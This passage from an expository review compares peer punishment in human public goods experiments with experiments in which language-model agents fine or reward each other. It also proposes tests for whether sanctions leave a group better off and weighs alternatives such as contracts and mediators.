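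The problem of who bears the loss from punishing others also changes with language-model agents. Unlike a reinforcement learner, a language model may keep punishing even when doing so lowers its own reward. Whether it punishes at all depends on how its developers trained it and what its owner wrote in the prompt.

A prompt can settle the matter completely. Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, had eight copies of Llama-3-70B eat out in groups of four and split the bill, so that anyone who ordered the expensive meal passed most of the extra cost to the others. The prompt gave each agent one of four strategies:

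- order the cheap meal and punish those who don't;
- order the cheap meal and never punish;
- order the expensive meal until punished, then switch for good;
- order the cheap meal, and punish both defectors and agents that fail to punish.

The agents always ordered as their strategies required and very reliably punished as instructed. After each meal, agents tended to copy the strategies of higher earners. When the prompt left the size of the fine to the model, the agents that defect until punished took over. When the prompt set c = 1 and e = 3 or 6, the two punishing strategies replaced them. There were only six simulations, one for each combination of starting mix and fine. They show that a language model can follow a written rule for punishing, but not whether it would punish if it could choose.

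### Fines or rewards

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, left that choice to the models. Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds. In each round:

1. An agent chose between a group whose members could sanction each other and a group whose members could not.
2. It received 20 tokens and played a public goods game with its group, at r = 1.6.
3. In the sanctioning group, it could spend up to 20 further tokens on the other members and keep the rest. A token of punishment took 3 from the target, and a token of reward gave the target 1.

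Agents saw the last five rounds, but the program reshuffled their labels every round, so no agent could track another across rounds. The prompt gave the agents no goal.

Agents in this game can make free-riding unprofitable by spending only a few tokens on fines. If all seven agents join the sanctioning group, an agent gains 20 × (1 − 1.6/7), or about 15.4 tokens, by contributing nothing. It loses 18 tokens if each of the other six spends one token on punishing it.

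The first row below comes from the human experiment that supplied the design. The last five rows cover reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

| Players | Average contribution | Chose sanctioning group | Punishment ÷ reward | Average payoff per round | Punishment tokens per agent per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 | – | – |
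| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 46.8 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 41.4 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 45.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 48.1 | 0.0 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 37.0 | 2.6 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 | 1.3 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 43.7 | 0.5 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 43.5 | 0.5 |
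| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 39.8 | 0.9 |

The last column estimates the amount of punishment from the payoffs. Without punishment, an agent would average 40 tokens plus 0.6 for each token contributed. Rewards only move tokens between agents, but each token of punishment destroys 4, so the amount of punishment is the shortfall from that average divided by 4.

Llama-3.3-70B contributed as much as people did, while o1-mini's contributions drifted towards zero and it left the sanctioning group. At low and medium reasoning effort, o3-mini contributed about the same amount every round. Contributions from o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini fluctuated, but each had only one run, compared with five for the others.

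Every model spent more on rewards than on punishment, whereas people did the opposite. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that the models understand deterrence, but a low ratio of punishment to rewards does not show that a model punished little. Llama agents punished about as much as o1-mini agents did, and their ratio is low because they spent most of their sanctioning tokens on rewards. Those rewards may have been effective. An agent that gets 3 tokens from each of six others gains 18, more than it could gain by contributing nothing, provided that the others withhold rewards from free-riders.

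Some of the punishment did harm. No Llama agent gave 5 tokens or fewer, so even Llama's fines fell on agents that were contributing. With high-effort o3-mini, punishment destroyed more than contributions created, so agents ended up with less than the 40 tokens they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished.

Other evidence suggests that models punish readily. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,068 language-model agents with 1,159 people in a one-off game. One player divided 30 points with another, and an onlooker with 10 points could give up between 0 and 9 of them to cancel the divider's earnings. All four models, which included o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, punished more often than people did. People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as punishment required more points. The models started punishing at a split of 16 to 14, punished about as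 often at 20 to 10, and were less sensitive to the number of points required.

The same two models therefore preferred rewards in one experiment and punished more readily than people in the other. The onlookers could not give rewards, so punishing was their only way to respond to an unfair split. They also had no later rounds in which anyone could retaliate against them. In the repeated game, the cooperative models mentioned retaliation in 31% of the explanations they gave for their sanctions, even though the reshuffled labels made it impossible to single out a punisher later. Liu and colleagues also asked the onlookers to rate their emotions before deciding, and a second experiment showed that asking this increased punishment.

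Models may also favour punishment less when they design the rules themselves. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents discussed and agreed on rules for their own societies in 30 runs across three environments. They often proposed penalties, but only ones that the simulation or an overseer would impose, never ones that an agent would pay to impose on another. An evolutionary search over rules in the same project did find peer punishment, in which an agent pays 1 to fine another 3. A designer who wants decentralised sanctions should probably write them into the system, because agents that draft their own rules may put an authority in charge.

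### Whether fines raise contributions

Llama's high contributions in the two-group experiment do not seem to depend on fines. It contributed 18.8 tokens when each token spent on punishment removed only 1 token from the target, and 18.5 when punishing cost three times as much. In the same tests, o1-mini contributed 6.1 and 3.3. Each test was run only once, and every version of the game had a sanctioning group, so the experiment cannot show what effect fines had on contributions.

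Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran the game with and without punishment. Four copies of a Qwen 2.5 model played ten rounds with 20 tokens each. The models ranged from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Every token in the pool returned 0.4 to each player. With punishment, an agent could then assign up to 10 points to each of the others, at c = 1 and e = 3 per point.

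| Parameters (billions) | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Change | Extra punishment per token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | −0.25 |

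Punishment lowered final contributions at every model size, whereas in people it raises them by about 12 tokens. Three of the models also punished cooperators (antisocial punishment), and they punished an agent more for each extra token it contributed. Only the largest model clearly targeted low contributors.

Human free-riders can use antisocial punishment as revenge. Teo found almost no link between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next. In the models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, the antisocial pattern was already strong in the first round, before there was anything to avenge. But in the 7-billion-parameter model, first-round punishment fell mostly on low contributors, so the pattern is not consistent across models.

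The comparison with people is weaker evidence against the models than it appears. Without punishment, human contributions fall over ten rounds, which leaves plenty of room for punishment to raise them. The models' contributions did not fall, and those of the 7-billion model could have risen by at most 4.4 tokens. More importantly, the published prompts for the contribution decision do not mention punishment. An agent that doesn't know it can be fined has no reason to contribute more, except perhaps an unexplained drop in its past earnings. The program also counted any answer it could not read as a decision not to punish, so the models may have tried to punish more than the results show. The results are good evidence that small models choose poor targets for punishment, but weak evidence that the threat of a fine has no effect on them. They also cover only one family of models, all far smaller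 than the leading ones.

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, used nearly the same game, with the same multiplier and fines, but put four different models in each group: Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. The prompt described the fines before agents contributed, and told each agent that its sole objective was to maximise its own score. Letting agents send non-binding messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% of what they held, but the average payoff over ten rounds fell from 184.4 to 127.5. If no agent had ever contributed or punished, each would have earned 200.

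Madmoun and Lahlou say the average fell because agents that signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. But exploitation only moves tokens between players, so it can't lower the average, and the loss must come from punishment. By the same arithmetic as before, each agent spent about 18 tokens punishing others over ten rounds without messages, and about 39 with them. Messages may have led agents to expect more of each other and to punish harder when they were disappointed.

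In a second version with a multiplier of 4, messages raised contributions from 55% to 100%. But with four players, each contributed token returns a full token to its owner, so players gain nothing by defecting. The reported payoff was 480, but full contribution should yield 800 under the stated rules. Every version allowed punishment, so the experiment cannot show whether punishment helped.

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025; AAMAS 2026) studies sanctions among ten agents who share a fishery. Each agent chose how hard to fish, could punish one other agent, and then proposed and voted on a rule for the community. The agents had to work out for themselves how fishing affected the stock. A run ended when the fish ran out, when an agent starved, or after 50 rounds.

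The researchers switched punishment off partway through only in runs with simple rule-based agents, and the fish then ran out sooner. With language models, they instead removed voting and information about others' success. Groups with neither lasted about 16 rounds, compared with 21 across all conditions. The published settings also list the punisher's cost as zero. If the language-model runs used that value, the second-order problem did not arise.

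None of these experiments tests the same language model both without peer punishment and with fines announced before it contributes. The main question for a designer, whether the threat of fines changes what the model contributes, therefore remains open.

### Newer models

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran the two-group experiment between January and March 2025, so its models are now old. Later work has studied the question in other settings. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), for example, includes a test of whether agents in a simulated marketplace will pay to punish defectors or leave the punishment to others.

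*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 3, in a five-player public goods game. Sanctions were centralised, since only a manager could punish. Grok contributed something in 16% of cases when it played only with copies of itself, and in every case under a manager. Under a manager, Qwen Plus's rate rose from 0% to between 56% and 76%.

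Much of that increase may have come from communication, because agents could talk in the games with a manager but not in the baseline. When agents could talk but had no manager, Grok reached 95% cooperation and Qwen 62%. A fairer test compared mixed groups with and without a manager, letting them talk in both cases. Removing the manager reduced cooperation by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in every mix that included Qwen, but by only 0.5 points in the mix without it. The threat of punishment thus seems to matter mainly when a group contains a persistent defector, which is also the case de Jong and Tuyls designed their sanctions to handle.

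### Why the results disagree

Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3 contributed an average of 18.7 and 14.3 tokens when they played with copies of themselves, but the mixed groups that contained both gave fewer than 10 when they could not communicate. The contrast is larger for GPT-4o, which averaged 13.7 tokens in the two-group experiment. Madmoun and Lahlou tested it with GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview and report 0% cooperation without messages at a multiplier of 4, where contributing did not lower a player's own payoff.

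The most likely reason is the instruction to maximise one's own score, which the two-group experiment left out. The mixed groups also could not give rewards, had no separate budget for sanctions and could not choose whom to play with, and these differences may have contributed.

Prompts can change behaviour on this scale. In another test by Madmoun and Lahlou, agents played several shorter games before the game with punishment. After each one, another model wrote strategic lessons from it for the next prompt. Agents given these lessons, which warned that cooperation tends to collapse, averaged 153.6 tokens in the final game, compared with 251.1 for agents given bland advice instead. One agent cited a lesson when it decided to punish a player that had given 10 tokens while the others gave 12 to 15.

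The sanction's name seems to matter much less. Teo called it a punishment, a deduction, a fee or points, and no label consistently raised contributions. Describing the two-group game as a community project did not change Llama's behaviour, but it reduced the share of o1-mini's contributions of 5 tokens or fewer from 69% to 46%, in a single run.

Developers also train models to be helpful and agreeable, which could explain why models contribute early and prefer rewards. Teo's comparison supports the explanation for early contributions. Models tuned to follow instructions opened with higher contributions than untuned versions of the same models, and this tuning affected opening contributions more than any other setting did. But agreeableness does not explain why models punish cooperators, or why onlookers punish a split of 16 to 14. A simpler explanation for the onlookers' behaviour is that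 they apply a rule that any unequal split is wrong.

The evidence on model size and reasoning ability is mixed. In the Qwen family, larger models settled at lower contributions, and only the largest aimed its punishment at low contributors. Reasoning models contributed less than the others in the two-group experiment, yet o3-mini contributed more at high reasoning effort than at low effort. In the fishery, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 kept its group going longer than any other model when fish were plentiful. It had no payoff formula to show that free-riding would raise its payoff, and it could vote on a common rule. Survival also depended on more than restraint, because some groups failed by catching too little to eat. The claim that reasoning makes models free-ride therefore holds only for a few models in one kind of game.

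Finally, some models hardly adjust between rounds. When Teo told the 32-billion-parameter model what the others would give, it matched changes in their contributions about as closely as people do. In repeated play, though, its contributions did not decline as people's do, and it rarely gave less in the last round, even when told it was the last. Fines can do little to change how such an agent plays, even if the others target them well. This fits the *NormGym* finding that language models learn little from seeing others penalised. But o1-mini moved towards contributing nothing over 15 rounds, so a model that responds more to experience will not necessarily become more cooperative.

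## Checking whether sanctions leave the group better off

When Madmoun and Lahlou let language-model agents exchange messages, contributions rose by about half, but the agents earned less because they spent more on punishing each other. A designer who measured only contributions would have judged the messaging a success. Every fine destroys reward, so fines leave the group better off only if they prevent a larger loss.

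### Normalised efficiency

Total reward after fines is a better measure, but it is hard to compare between games. Earning 25 tokens per player is good if the most a group could earn is 26, and poor if it is 60. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, therefore use normalised efficiency:

(actual reward − reward if nobody contributes) / (reward if everyone contributes everything − reward if nobody contributes)

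The rewards are group totals. With no fines, a group scores 0 if nobody contributes and 1 if everyone contributes everything. The score is negative if fines leave the group with less than it would have had if nobody had contributed or fined anyone.

In a public goods game without fines, the score equals the share of endowments that players contribute, because each contributed unit adds r − 1 to the total. With fines, the score is lower than that share by the fraction of the possible gain from cooperation that punishment destroyed.

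*Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2011) reports an experiment that shows how much the two can differ. Groups of three played 50 rounds. In each round, each player had 20 tokens and contributed all or none of them. Each contributed token returned 0.5 to every player, so a player earned 20 if nobody contributed and 30 if everyone did. In half of the versions, a contribution had a 10% chance of appearing in the public record as a refusal to contribute.

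| Contributions recorded wrongly | Fine per token spent | Average contribution | Average net reward | Normalised efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | no fines | 5.59 | 22.80 | 0.28 |
| 0% | 3 | 12.40 | 23.66 | 0.37 |
| 0% | 6 | 17.61 | 25.45 | 0.55 |
| 10% | no fines | 4.04 | 22.02 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 3 | 9.60 | 19.10 | −0.09 |
| 10% | 6 | 16.04 | 23.48 | 0.35 |

With recording errors and a fine of 3, players contributed more than twice as much as they did without fines, but their score was (19.10 − 20) / (30 − 20), or −0.09. Without punishment, the same contributions (9.60 out of 20) would have given a score of 0.48, so punishment destroyed 0.57 of the possible gain. This was partly because players fined after contributing were less likely to contribute in the next round.

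With only about 20 groups in each version, the fall in net reward from 22.02 to 19.10 could be due to chance. The rise in contributions is much more certain. Even so, a designer who checked only contributions would have missed the fall in net reward.

### What human players do with fines

Much of the case for copying human sanctions rests on *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000). Fehr and Gächter had 112 students in Zurich play a public goods game in groups of four, for ten rounds with fines and ten without. Fines raised the average contribution from 7.5 to 17.0 tokens out of 20 in groups that stayed together, and from 3.7 to 11.5 in groups that changed every round. Contributions dropped at once when the experimenters removed the option to fine.

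Net reward improved more slowly. The fixed groups earned less with fines than without them at first, but more from the fourth round onwards, and about 20% more by the last round. The changing groups earned more with fines only in the last two rounds. Players had to impose many fines early on to make the threat credible, and could punish less once contributions were high.

Fines seem to need time to leave the group better off. The University of Nottingham's *The benefits of punishment* (2008) describes an experiment that compared games of 10 and 50 rounds. Punishment was moderately harmful in the short games and highly beneficial in the long ones, where players seldom had to use it. Even in the long games, average earnings fell sharply in the last round, according to National Geographic's *Why punishment is worth it in the end*.

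Results from one city may not hold in another. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same ten-round game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Fines raised the average contribution from 9.3 to 18.0 tokens in Boston but left it almost unchanged in Muscat, at 10.0 without fines and 9.9 with them. Fines increased contributions in only 11 of the 16 cities, and National Geographic's *Winners don’t punish* reports that students in 13 of the 16 earned less on average when they could punish.

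Cities differed mainly in antisocial punishment, which Herrmann and colleagues define as fining someone who gave at least as much as the punisher. In some cities, students fined these players as heavily as they fined free-riders. Students contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment. Players did more of it after being fined in the previous round, so revenge is a likely motive. Antisocial punishment was also more common in countries with a weak rule of law. Software agents have no national background, but some of the language models that Teo tested also punished cooperators.

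### Retaliation

In most of these experiments, players could not see who had fined them. *In the long-run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis, 2012) also tested open fines. Each group of four played 30 rounds either without fines, with one chance per round to fine others anonymously, or with open fines. When fines were open, everyone saw who had fined whom and could respond with further fines in the same round or later. These are the averages per player for the last 15 rounds.

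| | No fines | Anonymous fines | Open fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 4.45 | 14.76 | 12.53 |
| Tokens spent on punishment | – | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Net reward | 22.67 | 27.69 | 24.34 |
| Normalised efficiency | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.36 |

By this stage, net reward was clearly higher with anonymous fines than without fines. Open fines kept contributions almost as high, but did not significantly improve net reward. Most of the extra punishment came from two of the ten groups, whose members were feuding. Retaliation therefore makes the long-run gain unreliable, but does not eliminate it in every group.

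Kamei and Tabero (2025) found similar results in *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*. They had 336 students play 15 rounds of a public goods game, some as individuals and some in teams of three. In the version with punishment, anyone who received a fine could strike back once. Players who had fined low contributors lost about as much to retaliation as players who had fined cooperators. Allowing punishment did not significantly improve contributions or earnings. Judging by the teams' chat logs, anger seems to have driven much of the retaliation.

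Even without anger, a learning agent that can identify its punisher may learn to retaliate because doing so reduces the fines it receives later. Hiding the punisher's identity prevents this, but it also stops agents from building a reputation for punishing defectors, which they could do in Dasgupta and Musolesi's experiments.

### When punishment pays

These experiments each changed one or two features of the game, which makes it hard to tell why their results differ. In a study published in *Science* in April 2026, Alsobay and colleagues varied 14 features at once. They tested 360 conditions on 7,100 people, who made 147,618 decisions. The conditions came in pairs that differed only in whether players could fine each other.

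Groups had 2 to 20 players and games lasted 1 to 30 rounds. Each contributed coin returned between 0.06 and 0.7 coins to every player. Games also differed in whether players could chat, see each other's earnings, and know who had punished them, and in how much a fine cost the punisher and the target.

The first wave covered 320 conditions, and the second tested the findings on 40 new ones.

| | Without fines | With fines |
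|---|---|---|
| Contributions, first wave | 73% | 80% |
| Contributions, second wave | 74% | 82% |
| Normalised efficiency, first wave | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Normalised efficiency, second wave | 0.72 | 0.68 |

Fines raised contributions and lowered net reward in both waves, although the fall in net reward in the second wave was only borderline statistically significant. In the first wave, players with fines contributed 80% but scored only 0.63, so punishment destroyed roughly 0.17 of the possible gain. The 0.17 figure is approximate because some games also let players reward each other.

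The effect of fines on efficiency varied greatly between games. In the first wave, where most conditions had only one group, Alsobay and colleagues sorted similar games into 20 clusters. Fines cut efficiency by 44% in the worst cluster, from 0.78 to 0.44, and raised it by 43% in the best, from 0.56 to 0.80. The second wave is more reliable because it had 8 to 12 groups per condition. Its results ranged from a 44% loss, from 0.72 to 0.40, to a 29% gain, from 0.63 to 0.81.

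The highest and lowest of 20 estimates usually exaggerate the true range. By the study's measure, only a little over a third of the variation between games reflected real differences, and the rest was sampling noise. But the real differences were large enough to predict. A statistical model trained on the first wave explained 53% of the variation in how well second-wave groups did with fines. The 553 experts and laypeople given the same task did little better on average than someone who always guessed the first-wave mean, and none beat the model.

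To find out which features mattered, Alsobay and colleagues shuffled the values of one feature at a time and measured how much the model's error grew.

| Feature | Increase in error | Effect on the benefit of punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Players can chat | 60% | Increases it |
| Money starts in the pool and players withdraw it | 18% | Increases it if players can withdraw any amount, reduces it if they must withdraw all or nothing |
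| Number of rounds | 11.5% | More rounds help only if players can chat |
| Players can reward each other | 4.6% | Increases it |
| Size of the fine relative to its cost | about 0 | No clear effect |

Chat was more than three times as important as any other feature. Chat may help because it lets players agree on what everyone should give and who should punish, but the experiment did not test this explanation. Letting players see each other's earnings weakened the benefit of longer games with chat. Players may have lost interest in enforcing a norm when they saw that free-riders earned more, or they may have feared revenge.

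The finding about the number of rounds conflicts with Engelmann and Nikiforakis's result. Their players could not talk but still gained from anonymous fines in the second half of a long game. Their groups had four members, while those in the larger study had up to 20, which may explain the difference. Neither result gives designers a reliable general rule.

The size of the fine a designer chooses can still matter, despite the last row of the table. People could make up for a weak fine by spending more coins on it, but an agent with a fixed fine cannot. Doubling the fine also clearly changed contributions in Ambrus and Greiner's experiment.

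It is also uncertain whether communication would help software agents as much, since messages coincided with more punishment among Madmoun and Lahlou's language models. In MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026), Abdullah Almaatouq, who led the study with Alsobay, warns against applying its findings directly to real settings and recommends running a similar experiment in the setting of interest. This is much easier with software agents, because a designer can run hundreds of conditions without recruiting anyone.

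### A test procedure for artificial agents

The basic test compares the same system with and without sanctions. Learning agents should train separately in each version, because agents trained under fines may keep contributing out of habit after the fines are removed. Each version also needs several runs, since a few bad groups can account for most of the damage.

The designer should record four things in every run:

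- contributions, as a share of what each agent could have given;
- net reward, after subtracting both the fines and the cost of imposing them;
- the distribution of net reward, including the lowest and highest;
- every fine, with the punisher, the target and what the target had contributed.

Normalised efficiency is easy to calculate in a public goods game, but in a simulated world the designer may not know the highest possible reward. One solution is to set 0 at the reward that selfish learners earn without sanctions, and 1 at the reward earned by agents trained together to maximise the group's total.

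A score above 1 then means the upper benchmark is too low or the agents have found a loophole. In one group that Alsobay and colleagues studied, 15 players agreed in the chat to spend all their coins on rewarding each other. Because each reward was worth more than it cost, the group scored 27, and the researchers excluded it. A designer who sees such a score should fix the environment, since learning agents will probably find the loophole again.

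Next, the designer adds agents that behave badly in known ways: one that never contributes, one that contributes but never punishes, and one that punishes cooperators. The table below shows their effect on the four-agent game with C = 10, r = 2, c = 1 and e = 3. All the other agents contribute everything and fine anyone who contributes nothing.

| Test agents | Contributions | Net rewards | Fines | Normalised efficiency |
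|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0 | 1.00 |
| One never contributes | 75% | 4, 4, 4, 6 | 3 | 0.45 |
| One never punishes | 100% | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0 | 1.00 |
| One never contributes, one never punishes | 75% | 4, 4, 5, 9 | 2 | 0.55 |
| One fines every cooperator | 100% | 7, 7, 7, 7 | 3 | 0.70 |

The agent that never punishes has no effect until there is a defector to punish, so the designer has to test the two together. It then earns a net reward of 5, against 4 for the agents that punish, and this gap measures the second-order problem. Efficiency is also higher in that row than with the defector alone because there are fewer fines, but the threat to other would-be defectors is weaker. In the last row, contributions are full and rewards are equal, so only net reward and the record of fines reveal the problem.

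The designer should then repeat the tests with different group sizes. If r stays at 2 while the group grows from 4 to 20, an agent's return on each unit it contributes falls from 0.5 to 0.1, so the temptation to defect grows. Keeping the return at 0.5 means raising r to 10, which makes cooperation far more valuable to the group. Alsobay and colleagues varied group size and the return separately, and a designer can do the same to separate their effects.

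The designer should also test the sanctions under observation errors, by misreporting a tenth of contributions, as Ambrus and Greiner did, and by hiding some defections. If contributions are higher than in the version without sanctions but net reward is lower, fining removes more reward than the extra contributions add at that level of error.

The final step is to remove the sanctions while the agents continue to learn. Net reward may rise at first, because the fines stop before contributions fall. With one permanent defector in the four-agent game, normalised efficiency rises from 0.45 to 0.75 as soon as the fines stop, then falls to 0 if the other three agents learn to contribute nothing. Ending the test too early would therefore make the sanctions look purely harmful. If contributions never fall, either the sanctions were unnecessary or the agents do not respond to reward. The designer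 can tell which by changing the rewards directly.

### Signs of failure

One sign of a punishment spiral is that fines do not decline once contributions have settled. In Engelmann and Nikiforakis's experiment, players spent similar amounts on punishment in the first 15 rounds, 0.96 tokens with anonymous fines and 1.05 with open ones. Spending later fell to 0.29 in one version but stayed at 0.80 in the other, so a short test would have missed the feuds. Another sign is that agents who have been fined are more likely to fine others, whatever those others contributed. To check for a spiral, a designer can have a test agent fine cooperators for a while and then stop. If the others go on fining each other, the system has a spiral. A designer could also detect the universal punishment that developed in the Coin Game under the Classifier Norm Model by looking for fines that never decline.

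A harmful or pointless norm is harder to notice, because fines may be rare if everyone obeys it. People often copy how much others punish. Li, Molleman and van Dolder (2020), in *Conditional punishment*, told participants how heavily earlier players had punished defectors. Those who followed this example raised their own punishment from about 0.8 points to 6.5 as the earlier level rose from 0 to 10. Participants could punish only defectors, so the study doesn't show whether people also copy whom others punish. Still, agents that copy each other's punishment could keep a useless rule in force.

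A norm may be pointless or harmful if obedience increases but net reward does not. To check, the designer can make one agent break the norm and see how the others' rewards change before any fines. If they lose nothing but punish the agent anyway, the norm is probably pointless, and if they gain, it is harmful.

This check can miss a convention that works but is worse than another. Some of the populations that Vinitsky and colleagues trained settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred. A single agent that planted red berries would still have slowed the growth of everyone else's blue ones. The designer has to switch the whole group to red to find out whether red would be better.

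Finally, agents may fine someone who cannot contribute more. Suppose an agent in the two-player game has only 5 units and gives them all to a partner that gives 10. Under de Jong and Tuyls's rule, the partner fines the agent half the time, so the agent loses an average of 1.5 per game. Giving less would only increase the fines. To detect this problem, the designer should include a test agent with a small endowment and check whether it keeps receiving fines when it contributes everything it has. How much such an agent should give depends on the fairness standard for unequal agents.

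The damage can grow if fines reduce what an agent can contribute later. Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) give the example of hunters who punish a companion for not fighting hard enough. The punishment leaves both sides with less energy for the next day's hunt, so the group eats less and grows weaker. They suggest that heavy punishment in early rounds could cancel the benefits of fines in long games. In the test, an agent weakened this way would contribute fewer units after each fine while still giving everything it had, whereas an agent that simply refused to contribute more would have plenty left. In an open system, the environment has to track each agent's holdings, because an outside agent could understate its own to avoid fines.

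## When contracts, mediators or institutions do better

If fines fail tests like these, the designer can change their size or replace them. Game theorists have found several other ways to make cooperation worthwhile for selfish agents, and most of them destroy no reward.

### Alternatives to peer fines

In the earlier two-agent public goods game with C = 10 and r = 1.5, both agents earn 5 if both contribute everything. A lone defector earns 7.5 while its partner loses 2.5.

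- In repeated play, the same two agents keep meeting, and each stops contributing for good once the other defects. Defecting gains an agent 2.5 once and costs it 5 in every later round, so it doesn't pay if the chance of another round is above one in three.
- With reputation records, partners change, but each agent can see how its new partner has treated others.
- Under a binding contract, the agents agree in advance on payments between them that depend on what each one does. For example, an agent that keeps its 10 might have to pay the other 3.
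- A mediator is a program to which agents can delegate their decisions, and whose rules everyone knows. It could contribute 10 for each agent if both delegate, and nothing if only one does. An agent then never does worse by delegating.
- A central enforcer, which the designer appoints or the agents elect, watches everyone and imposes the penalties itself.

The contract's payment of 3 deters defection just as a fine of e = 3 would, but the money goes to the lone contributor, who ends up with 0.5. The pair gets 5 in total. If the contributor instead imposes the fine at a cost of c = 1, the contributor ends up with −3.5 and the pair with only 1. The agents agree on the contract's payments themselves, whereas in mechanism design the designer sets such charges.

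### Tests with language models

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) compares repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts. It proves that all four can sustain any outcome that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the original game, in the sense that no agent could gain by changing its plan at any point, even one that play would not normally reach. Repetition and reputation also need a high enough chance of further rounds, and reputation needs records that cover partners' past partners. The proof does not guarantee cooperation, because it is also an equilibrium for everyone to defect and reject every contract.

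The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. All six are now well behind the leading models. Each was instructed to maximise its own points in a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, the Traveller's Dilemma, and a trust game in which one player decides whether to invest with another, who decides whether to share the return.

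A score of 0 means the group earned what it would if everyone defected, and 1 means it earned what it would if everyone cooperated. The last column gives the score after 1,000 steps of simulated selection, in which models that earned more became more common.

| Mechanism | All games | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's Dilemma | Trust | All games, after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
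| None | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including partners' past partners | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | – |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

Contracts worked best overall, followed by mediation. Cooperation was much weaker when partners changed every round than when the same agents kept meeting, even though the models could see their new partners' records. Longer records weakened cooperation further. The models even cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. Dasgupta and Musolesi's learners also defected when they could rely only on reputations and memory.

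The overall ranking hides large differences between games. Repetition did better than contracts in the trust game but far worse in the public goods game, probably because an agent that stops contributing in response to one defector also hurts the third player. Contracts and mediation raised rewards even in the Traveller's Dilemma, where de Jong and Tuyls's sanctions fail.

The models wrote the contracts and the mediators' rules. Each model proposed a contract or mediator, all of them voted, and each then decided whether to accept the winner. One good proposal was often enough. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made contributing at least as profitable as defecting, whatever the others did. Mediation did less well partly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the mediator that had won the vote.

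Selection raised cooperation to nearly 100% under repetition, mediation and contracts. This is encouraging for a system whose owners can switch models, but selection chose only among the same six models, none of which learned new ways to exploit a contract.

A high total payoff does not guarantee a fair split. Under contracts in the public goods game, Qwen averaged 1.78 points and Claude averaged 0.85, less than the 1 point each player gets when nobody contributes. Claude's average varied widely between runs, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. But a contract can move any amount between agents, so an overly generous agent can subsidise the others.

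Tewolde and colleagues did not test costly peer punishment, so their results don't show how it compares with contracts or mediation. They also assumed perfect enforcement, since the program carried out every contract and recorded every action correctly. The results show that language models can find and accept good agreements under these conditions.

### Punishment outside the laboratory

Human communities also seem to favour ways of enforcing rules that put little burden on the enforcers. Guala (2012), in *Reciprocity*, accepts laboratory experiments on costly punishment as evidence about people's motives, but not as evidence that such punishment holds real communities together. In accounts of small societies without a central authority, he finds that people deal with economic free-riders mainly through ridicule, gossip, ostracism and joint action. Only 2% of the 171 episodes of punishment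 that an anthropologist recorded in Botswana involved physical confrontation.

In one of Guala's examples, a Mbuti hunter in central Congo secretly set his net in front of everyone else's. The others mocked him, a headman invited him to leave, and the group took his meat and ate it. They punished him as a group, without destroying anything.

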